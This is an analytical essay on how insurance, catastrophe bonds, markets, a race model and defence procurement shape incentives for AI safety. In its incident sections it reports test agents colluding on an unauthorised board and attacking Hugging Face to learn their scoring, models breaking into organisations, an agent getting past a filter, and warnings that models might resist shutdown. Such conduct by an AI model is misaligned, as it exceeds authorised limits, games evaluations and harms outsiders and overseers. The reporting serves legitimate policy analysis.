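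He still thinks crude prices would be useful for AI. If premiums rose with the number of people using a model, developers would have a reason to release models more slowly. That might help in a race, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of users.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of insurance working. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers wouldn't offer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which channelled liability to the operators, required them to buy insurance and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover. Operators later took over the government's share of the risk by agreeing to pay for one another's accidents.

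The cover now has two layers. Since January 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required the operator of a large plant to carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15.8 billion, which brings the total to $16.3 billion, the limit of the operators' liability. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but it has not set aside any money. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

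The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, while the first gives insurers a reason to inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to rate plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those they rate poorly. Trout reports that these ratings agree reasonably well with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Accident records later showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

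But the government also inspects nuclear plants, so nobody can say how safe insurers alone would have made them. The operators formed their own mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. Adjusted for inflation, the private layer of cover has barely grown since 1957, which suggests that even a profitable pool with decades of experience is reluctant to cover a larger loss.

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for protection against claims above $16.3 billion. Defenders point out that the pool offers victims far more than a single bankrupt utility could, and that taxpayers have never had to pay for an accident at a commercial plant. But free protection has value even before anyone uses it, just as fire insurance does in a year without fires.

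The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the odds of an accident. Suppose that one in 100 accidents with serious core damage did $100 billion of harm beyond the cap. If accidents with serious core damage happened once in 400 reactor-years, as the insurers estimated, the free protection would be worth $2.5 million per reactor each year. At the government's old estimate, it would be worth $50,000. The cap may weaken operators' incentives less than you would expect from either figure, since they would also lose the reactor in a bad accident. Trout thinks that, beyond some level of damages, a higher limit would hardly make companies more careful.

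Several conditions help to explain why insurers did better with reactors than with computer networks. Frontier AI has some of each:

| | Cyberattacks | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Many companies of every kind | Operators of some 95 reactors | A few large developers |
| Insurers | Many competitors | One specialist liability pool | No specialist pool for catastrophes |
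| Main causes of loss | Attackers who change tactics | Accidents | Accidents and misuse |
| Who must pay | Often unclear | The operator | Often unclear |
| Pace of technical change | Fast | Slow | Very fast |

Trout's mandate would make the policyholders and the insurer resemble those in nuclear power, and a strict liability law could determine who pays. But even with both, the technology would change too quickly for an inspector's findings to stay accurate for long.

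### Insurers retreat from AI

Most business policies written before generative AI became popular do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. Many insurers now want to exclude such losses. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, but CSIS expects many to do so when policies next come up for renewal.

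Specialist AI cover is growing from a low base. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, and Beazley asks clients how they govern AI before covering them. But the specialist policies CSIS describes cover at most $25–50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

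CSIS blames the retreat mainly on missing information. Insurers often can't see which models a client uses, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk: nobody knows how large the losses could be or how often they will occur, and clients know much more than insurers do. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could also lead to thousands of claims at once.

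The think tank recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. It says insurance regulators should work with the federal government on the new exclusions before the wording becomes standard, and Congress should prepare a layered scheme like Price-Anderson for losses too large for private insurers. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems and speed up work on the standards those organisations would use.

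The database would supply the information that cyber insurers lacked for 20 years, and it is the cheapest of the four options. The layered scheme would raise the argument about subsidies. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to relying on licensed checkers and would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

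Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it went from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year. But CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and AI is spreading much faster.

CSIS is chiefly concerned that businesses will adopt AI too slowly. Exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A business without cover pays for its own mistakes, which removes the moral hazard, but it also has no insurer to inspect it. The comparison with Iranian tankers doesn't fit the leading developers, because a lack of insurance doesn't stop them from operating. OpenAI has kept building more powerful models with too little cover to pay for one large lawsuit.

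### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might cover disasters that insurers won't. Reti and Weil have proposed that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, used them for earthquake insurance in 2020.

Suppose a developer issues $500 million of three-year bonds. The money goes into a trust, where it earns 4% a year in safe investments. The developer adds 8%, or $40 million a year, so investors receive $60 million a year in all. The trust pays out if the developer's models cause more than $1 billion of harm, and the payout rises evenly from zero at that threshold to the full $500 million at $2 billion of harm.

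At the end of the second year, a model causes $1.6 billion of harm. That is 60% of the way from the lower figure to the upper one, so the trust pays $300 million towards the victims' claims and returns $200 million to the investors. Including $120 million of interest, the investors have recovered $320 million of their $500 million. The developer has paid $80 million for the protection and must find the remaining $1.3 billion elsewhere.

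Before any accident, the bonds could also act as a market signal. Investors who heard that the developer had cut its safety team might sell, and the developer would have to offer a higher rate on its next bonds. If the extra rate rose from 8% to 12%, the developer would pay another $20 million a year, a small sum for a company that hopes to win a trillion-dollar market.

The bonds could fail because lawyers might argue for years over whether a model caused a cyberattack and how much harm it did, whereas instruments can measure an earthquake within minutes. Investors also have no history from which to estimate the odds, and the developer knows more about its models than they do. Investors buy catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might well cause one.

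The risk of human extinction would not affect the price. An investor who thought extinction likely would have no reason to demand a higher rate, because he would not be alive to bear the loss.

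## Customers, investors and competitors

Customers and investors can punish a company without going to court, by taking their money elsewhere. They do so readily when its product loses them money, but have much less reason to when it harms somebody else.

### What customers will pay for

A chatbot subscription might be worth $20 a month if it didn't have a fault that wastes $3 of the average user's time. Users who notice the fault will pay only $17. If the developer can fix it for $1 a user, it can charge $20 and gain $2 a user. If the fault instead has no effect on users but lets fraudsters steal $3 from strangers for every subscription sold, users will still pay $20, and the developer will lose $1 a user by fixing it.

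Trout reviews economic models of accidents to customers, which generally show that competition partly replaces lawsuits in making companies take care. This requires customers to be able to judge the product, and companies tend to take less care the less their customers can tell about it. A good reputation can partly make up for what customers can't tell, but it protects them less well as the number of competitors grows.

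Customers can judge everyday errors in AI fairly well. Researchers publish tables of how often each model "hallucinates", or presents invented claims as fact, and unreliability has slowed the use of AI in the core business of finance. A company that eliminated hallucination would win many customers, so developers work on the problem without a government order. Users find it harder to see what a company does with their data, or to notice that a chatbot is slowly reinforcing their delusions.

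Customers may still care about harm to strangers who could sue them. Businesses worried that AI-generated text and pictures would infringe copyright, so Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to defend business customers or pay their legal bills. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin report in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. The customers were protecting themselves, but the promises moved the cost of infringement to the companies that choose the training data.

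### Purchasing as a safety rule

Large buyers can demand safety as well as a low price. Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose that buyers of AI write safety tests and reporting duties into their contracts. They compare this to an American procedure that gives a medical device quicker approval if its manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Similarly, an AI developer that met agreed safety benchmarks would find it easier to win large contracts.

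Their evidence comes from other industries. When millions of people began using Zoom during the pandemic, weaknesses in its encryption threatened its reputation. The company hired outside security firms to examine its software and introduced end-to-end encryption. NASA's strict standards for the contractors that built the Apollo spacecraft shaped the aerospace industry for decades.

Both cases involve harm to the user. Zoom's customers wanted private calls, and NASA was buying spacecraft for its own astronauts, but a cabin fire still killed three of them in 1967. The comparison with medical devices is even weaker, because a manufacturer needs the government's permission to sell its device, whereas no corporate buyer can keep a product off the whole market.

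Walmart and Apple are better examples, because the labour and environmental standards they set for their suppliers mostly benefit people other than shoppers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that these standards have considerable influence, but give no figures for how much conditions improved. Large buyers of AI may have similar power. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, Anthropic said it expected to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic would have to listen if a few of those customers insisted on better protection for people who aren't its customers, but they would need a reason to do so.

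### How investors price a disaster

Before they invest, careful investors carry out due diligence, an investigation of a company's accounts, contracts, lawsuits and management. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want investors in AI to examine models, data and safeguards too, and to favour companies that manage their risks well. They describe an investor's choice with a formula for risk-adjusted value:

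RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the average return the investor expects, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation.

The formula shows why the risk of a catastrophe may hardly affect an investment's value to investors. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI developer, with a 99% chance of making $100 billion and a 1% chance of losing their stake because a model causes a disaster. Their expected return is $98.9 billion, and with *λ* = 1 the risk-adjusted value is about $88 billion. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $10 billion, and the project may still be worth having. If it would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, more than the investors expect to make. The risk-adjusted value to them is still about $88 billion, because limited liability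 means shareholders can lose only what they put in.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that *E*(*X*) leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. To address this, they propose that AI companies disclose risks in a standard form that investors, insurers and buyers can compare. In their model, an investor's dislike of risk, *λ*, rises or falls exponentially with how much less the investor knows than the company. With their illustrative values, one unit of this knowledge gap either raises *λ* by 65% or lowers it by 39%. Disclosure would therefore reassure some investors and frighten off others, and those reassured might put more money into a dangerous project than before.

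The strongest evidence that investors care about harm to strangers comes from BP, and it suggests that they take such harm seriously when the law makes the company pay for it. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP lost 55% of its market value, or $105 billion, and eventually paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements. Moreira Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing BP to disclose its risks and shift money towards renewable energy. But investors had not made BP drill safely before the disaster, and afterwards they had a very large legal bill to worry about.

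Some investors have promised to look further ahead. According to Moreira Tomei and colleagues, 1,395 investors who manage a total of $59 trillion have endorsed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment. The principles commit them to consider more than financial results, but not to sell any particular share.

Investors' short horizons are another difficulty. If a company has a 1% chance of disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A fund manager who avoids the company because of that risk, even though it is profitable, may well lose his clients in the meantime. In theory, even an investor who plans to sell next month should care about later risks because they reduce what the next buyer will pay, but this works only if that buyer sees the danger and expects to bear it.

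People who foresee a disaster can also bet on it by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back after the price has fallen. Their sales lower the price in advance and so act as a market signal. But as with catastrophe bonds, nobody has a reason to move the price by betting on human extinction. The blogger thezvi observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Share prices might therefore signal an accident the size of Deepwater Horizon but not human extinction.

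### A race to the precipice

A developer that wants to be careful also has to consider its competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these parts:

- *n* teams compete;
- each team has a capability *c* somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely;
- each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
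- the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins;
- the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*;
- *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners on safety.

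Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same *s* and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when:

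*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team has a 50% chance of building a working AI if both are completely safe. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Nine-tenths of those wins are safe, so its chance of building a working AI rises to 53.6%. The other team has the same incentive, and the cuts continue until both teams reach *s* = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all wins are disasters, so each team's chance of building a working AI falls to 25% and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would have done better if both had stayed safe, but a team that stayed safe alone would have done worse.

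The answer changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. These chances of disaster follow from the model's equations:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

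The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers it is weak has reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

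AI companies publish their models' test scores to attract customers, so the actual race is probably closest to the last column. This is a problem for Moreira Tomei and colleagues, who want companies to disclose more. They could ask for information about safeguards rather than capabilities, but testing whether a model can do something dangerous also reveals how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge or build trust, and they concede that secrecy would make trust harder to build.

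The model leaves out customers, who might abandon a careless team before it finished, and it assumes that a team can be completely safe if it chooses to be. It also doesn't count harm to bystanders, so a team that causes a disaster gets a payoff of zero however many other people die. But the result doesn't depend on harm to others, since each team is risking its own success.

The model also leaves out the teams' finances, although Trout cites studies in which firms with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Anthropic had plenty of money, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Yet on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic thought it would lose to its rivals unless its models took over the work of improving themselves.

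### Shared research and shared blame

Competitors also benefit from one another's safety research. If a method would cost $100 million to develop and save each of five developers $40 million in accident losses, the five together would gain $100 million after paying for it. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, so each waits for another to do it.

Trout thinks AI safety research is especially prone to this problem because ideas are easy to copy. The research also has a fixed, upfront cost, so a developer with a fifth of the market has less to gain from it than one with the whole market. Developers do invest in safety methods that also improve their products, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, but research on rare catastrophes doesn't bring in revenue this way. As evidence that developers neglect such research, Trout cites rushed tests for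 dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. Fewer researchers answered "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected than everyday ones. A change in wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it fits his other evidence.

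Companies share the blame for an accident, just as they share the benefit of research. Three Mile Island damaged every American nuclear operator, and after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. American operators responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mainly on peer pressure. In one case the institute passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, and the owner's top executives lost their jobs. Trout considers the institute an unusually successful example of an industry policing itself, but it was backed by the regulator's power to revoke licences.

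A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide their faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose bad practices at both companies, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a rival that caused an incident would bear only part of the damage to the industry.

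### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably done it. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

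METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The harm fell on an outsider during testing, where customers have the least reason to react.

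OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept growing. The Business Times reported in mid-August that it had passed $40 billion a year at the recent rate of sales. Later figures from unnamed sources conflict. Axios put the total near $70 billion at the end of September, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) says a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI also told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and that lower prices on cheaper models had increased usage. It declined to comment publicly.

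OpenAI's hoped-for valuation is just as uncertain. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March. By November its asking price was reportedly $1.25 trillion before new investment, compared with the asking price of $1.4 trillion in Bloomberg's September report.

OpenAI's revenue might still have grown faster without the attack, as a better model and lower prices came soon afterwards and could have hidden any loss. But any customers who left because of the attack were too few to stop OpenAI from growing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted.

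Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter but disappointing by its standards. The explanations thezvi offers are that users disliked several of its models, that one had problems with data retention, and that Astra was impressive. If so, customers were reacting to disappointing products, and some may have moved to the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

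### Why the companies paused

Both companies slowed down, at least briefly. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Loss of customers is a poor explanation for either decision. Fear of government action is a better one, since Axios later reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the breach began only in September, too late to explain the August pauses. The companies also had a practical reason to stop, because another training run might have led to another attack.

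OpenAI paused again in September, this time suspending all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, which would make fear of the state the obvious motive. If the Press Trust of India's account is right, OpenAI accepted a costly interruption after an incident that had done little visible harm. That is better evidence of conviction, though a company might also do this to avoid a larger and more expensive accident.

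Market pressure best explains what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers would have had their own reason to care about this fault, since an agent that exceeds its instructions may delete its owner's files as well as attack a stranger. They soon had another version to look forward to, as thezvi did with 6.2.

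Competition instead weakened Anthropic's safety commitments in February 2026, when the company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely resembles the race model with full information, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Even without the old promise, Anthropic paused its riskiest training for several weeks in August, but this was much less than a halt to development.

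In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone.

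The essay is weak evidence of Amodei's conviction, though he may well believe what he wrote. In the two-team example, an agreement to be completely safe doubles each team's chance of building a working AI, so even a team that cared only about winning would want one. If Anthropic slowed down on its own, that would be stronger evidence, because it would give up something its rivals could gain.

### What investors made of the warnings

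Anthropic's prospectus gave investors a chance to react publicly to the dangers of the company's technology. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might resist being shut down, and that they might improve faster than it could test them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic might be unable to insure against damages from a catastrophe.

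Investors have learned to discount such warnings. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, thought Anthropic's were different because the company was asking for money to develop more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities might outpace its safety.

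The shares went on sale on 19 November 2026 at $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78. They closed at about $97, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it had yet to issue. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November. But The Paypers links those cuts to a company briefing on its finances and a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100, not to the warnings about catastrophe. Some investors may have decided that the possible profits were worth the danger. The share price is not evidence of how many did, and it would leave out most of the harm to others.

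Many of the buyers would not have done the kind of investigation that Moreira Tomei and colleagues have in mind. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares automatically to match a list, would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A further $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with chips or computing power and profit when it uses more. Index funds do have one reason to worry about harm to outsiders, because they also own shares in many of the companies that a rogue model might attack. But they can do little about it, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can elect most of the board. That arrangement could equally protect cautious or reckless decisions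 from shareholders who object to them.

Investors were more worried about money. Khaleej Times reports that many had come to doubt whether the industry's profits would ever justify its spending and debts. Those doubts could slow AI development by making money harder to raise, but they could also make a company that has already committed money more reluctant to stop. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year. If Anthropic shut down its models for six months to make them safer, it would still owe $22–32 billion for computers it wasn't using.

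## How public money removes the test of profit

Anthropic must earn the money for its computers or find investors who believe it will. A government programme needs only a budget, so it can carry on when a company with the same results would have to stop.

### Taxes instead of sales

A company whose product nobody wants runs out of money. Taxpayers can't cancel their payments to a weapons laboratory, so its work can continue as long as the legislature votes to fund it. Hartley's *The Case for Markets in Defence* (2023), a study for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, points out that a military unit can't go bankrupt or be taken over by someone who thinks they could run it better.

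Major weapons are sold in what economists call a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. Smith (2022) explains in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* that the home government is usually the only domestic buyer. It often pays for the research too, decides which foreign countries may buy the weapons, and may even own the factory. When one ministry wants a missile, there are no other customers whose refusal might suggest that the ministry is mistaken, as there would be if ninety of a hundred airlines turned down a new aircraft. A ministry that buys AI, by contrast, is usually one customer among many.

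A government buyer may also cover a supplier's losses. A company that spends $3 billion on a product worth $2 billion normally loses $1 billion. A weapons contractor that does the same may get the whole $3 billion back from the defense ministry, plus a fee. The ministry pays with taxpayers' money, so neither it nor the contractor suffers a loss that would make it stop.

Finally, security has no market price. Hartley calls defence a classic public good. The air defence of London protects one resident without leaving less protection for the next, and nobody can exclude a resident who hasn't paid, so no firm can sell it to Londoners individually and find out what they would pay. Londoners vote instead, but on schools, taxes and defence all at once, so nobody can tell from the result whether a particular missile was worth its cost.

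Much of a weapon's value also depends on what a rival has. Bellais (2009), in *Defense innovation at any (out of control) cost?*, argues that the pursuit of technological superiority continued to drive military research in America and Europe long after the Cold War. A ministry can't measure the harm of falling behind the way a company can count lost sales, so it has to guess, and the officials who make the guess often want the weapon.

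### The soft budget constraint

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai popularised the term "soft budget constraint" to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies could go on losing money. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must live on its earnings and whatever it can borrow against them. It has a soft one if it expects a funder to cover its losses so that it can carry on. The help might be a subsidy, a tax concession or a loan that the bank doesn't expect to get back. A manager who is confident of such help will take on projects he would otherwise refuse, even if he never needs it. Insurance creates the same moral hazard, but an insured firm has to pay a premium.

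Kornai's idea fits weapons contractors well. Smith explains that a firm has reason to bid too low, because it knows that a government committed to a weapon will have to pay to get it finished. The government may be glad to believe the bid, since politicians want something to announce, officers want the weapon and civil servants need to spend their budgets. People in the trade call this a "conspiracy of optimism", though it requires no coordination. Most of the people who believed the bid have also changed jobs by the time the extra cost is due. Smith cites British figures in which the median project ran for 77 months and the median official in charge of one had held the post for 22.

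The idea applies less well to a defence ministry as a whole. The ministry gets a limited sum each year, and an overrun on one project often takes money from another. The budget constraint can therefore be soft for a favoured missile but hard for everything else. According to Smith, a third of Britain's urgent purchases for the fighting in Iraq filled gaps that the ministry had already identified but considered too low a priority for its regular budget.

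The test of profit is even harder to apply to research. Kornai's firms sold things, so an accountant could at least see the loss. A laboratory working on a new weapon may sell nothing for ten years. Its closest equivalent to a loss is a cost overrun, which compares spending with an estimate rather than with the weapon's value. A programme can therefore stay within its budget and still waste money or endanger people nearby.

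Governments can enforce budget limits more strictly if they want to. Smith cites Kapstein and Oudot, who credit France with containing the cost of its weapons from the early 1990s through firm budgets, better contracts and government engineers who understood what they were buying. Even so, France had serious trouble with its nuclear-powered aircraft carrier.

### Who pays for an overrun

The contract determines how much of a loss reaches the contractor. A simple formula covers the main types:

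*π* = *F* + *s*(*T* − *C*)

Here *π* is the contractor's profit, *F* the target fee, *T* the target cost and *C* the actual cost. The contractor's share of any difference between target and actual cost is *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the two sides agree on a target cost of $2 billion and a fee of $150 million, and the work then costs $2.5 billion. There is a $500 million overrun to divide:

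| Contract | Contractor's share, *s* | Contractor's profit | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 0 | $150m | $2.65bn |
| Shared overrun | 0.2 | $50m | $2.55bn |
| Fixed price | 1 | −$350m | $2.15bn |

Suppose the contractor could have prevented the overrun by moving its best engineers from another job, giving up $60 million in profit there. It would gain *s* × $500 million by moving them, so it would do so only if *s* were above 0.12, which it is not under the cost-plus contract.

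A fixed price can make a contractor bear its own cost overruns, but contractors charge extra for that risk, and the price may not stay fixed. In 1997 GEC-Marconi signed fixed-price contracts to build Astute submarines for the Royal Navy. BAE took over the business, and in 2003 the two sides renegotiated after costs rose sharply. The cost of the first three boats rose from a forecast £2.2 billion to £3.5 billion. BAE wrote down its profits by £750 million and said it would never accept a fixed price again, so the contract did make it bear some of the overrun, but much less than a fixed price implies.

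Large profits can be just as hard to keep. Smith describes how Ferranti made £5.7 million on a £12 million fixed-price contract for the guidance system of Britain's Bloodhound missile. When the profit became public in 1964, there was an outcry, and Ferranti had to repay part of the money. An earlier cost-plus contract with the same firm had cost twenty times the original estimate, and hardly anybody had complained. So in practice *s* may be lower than the contract states whenever the full profit or loss would be politically awkward.

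When a technology is dangerous, making the contractor bear only a small share of the costs (a low *s*) also has an advantage. A contractor on a fixed price keeps every dollar it cuts from testing if the ministry can't see the difference in quality. On a cost-plus contract, it can test for another year without losing its fee, and the extra testing might be worth the overrun.

### What the auditors found

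The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for Congress, covers 104 American weapons programmes with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive over a year, by $122 billion in total, while 16 had become cheaper, by $47 billion. Some of the increase came from larger orders, including more aircraft carriers, rather than overruns. The average programme is now expected to take just over 12 years to deliver its first usable version. These figures exclude classified programmes, which account for a substantial part of military spending.

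A few large programmes can dominate such totals. In GAO's 2025 assessment, Pentagon weapons costs had grown by nearly $50 billion in a year. Bertuca (2025), in *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays*, reports that 73% of this growth came from Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for its land-based nuclear missiles.

Sentinel also shows how a programme can survive after breaking its budget. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, the Pentagon is supposed to cancel a programme whose costs have risen too far, but Smith notes that it rarely does, because the defence secretary can report that the programme is essential. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* put Sentinel's cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. The programme continued after the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William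 LaPlante, certified it as essential to national security and said that there was no alternative, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. John Garamendi, a congressman who opposes Sentinel, complained that the review had not considered whether the country needed its current number of land-based missiles. By February 2026 the first flight was about four years late and the true cost was still uncertain, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

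Overruns alone don't prove that budgets are soft, because it is hard to estimate the cost of something nobody has built before. Smith compares buying weapons to renovating a house, which also tends to run late and over budget. But a householder who runs out of money has to stop. In 2010 a new British government considered cancelling two half-built aircraft carriers and found that this would cost more than finishing them.

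*Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (Noll, 2003) gives a political reason why failing public programmes are harder to cancel than private ones. Cancellation eliminates jobs and exposes a failed investment, and politicians don't want the blame for either. Sentinel involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, so senators from all five may have reason to oppose its cancellation.

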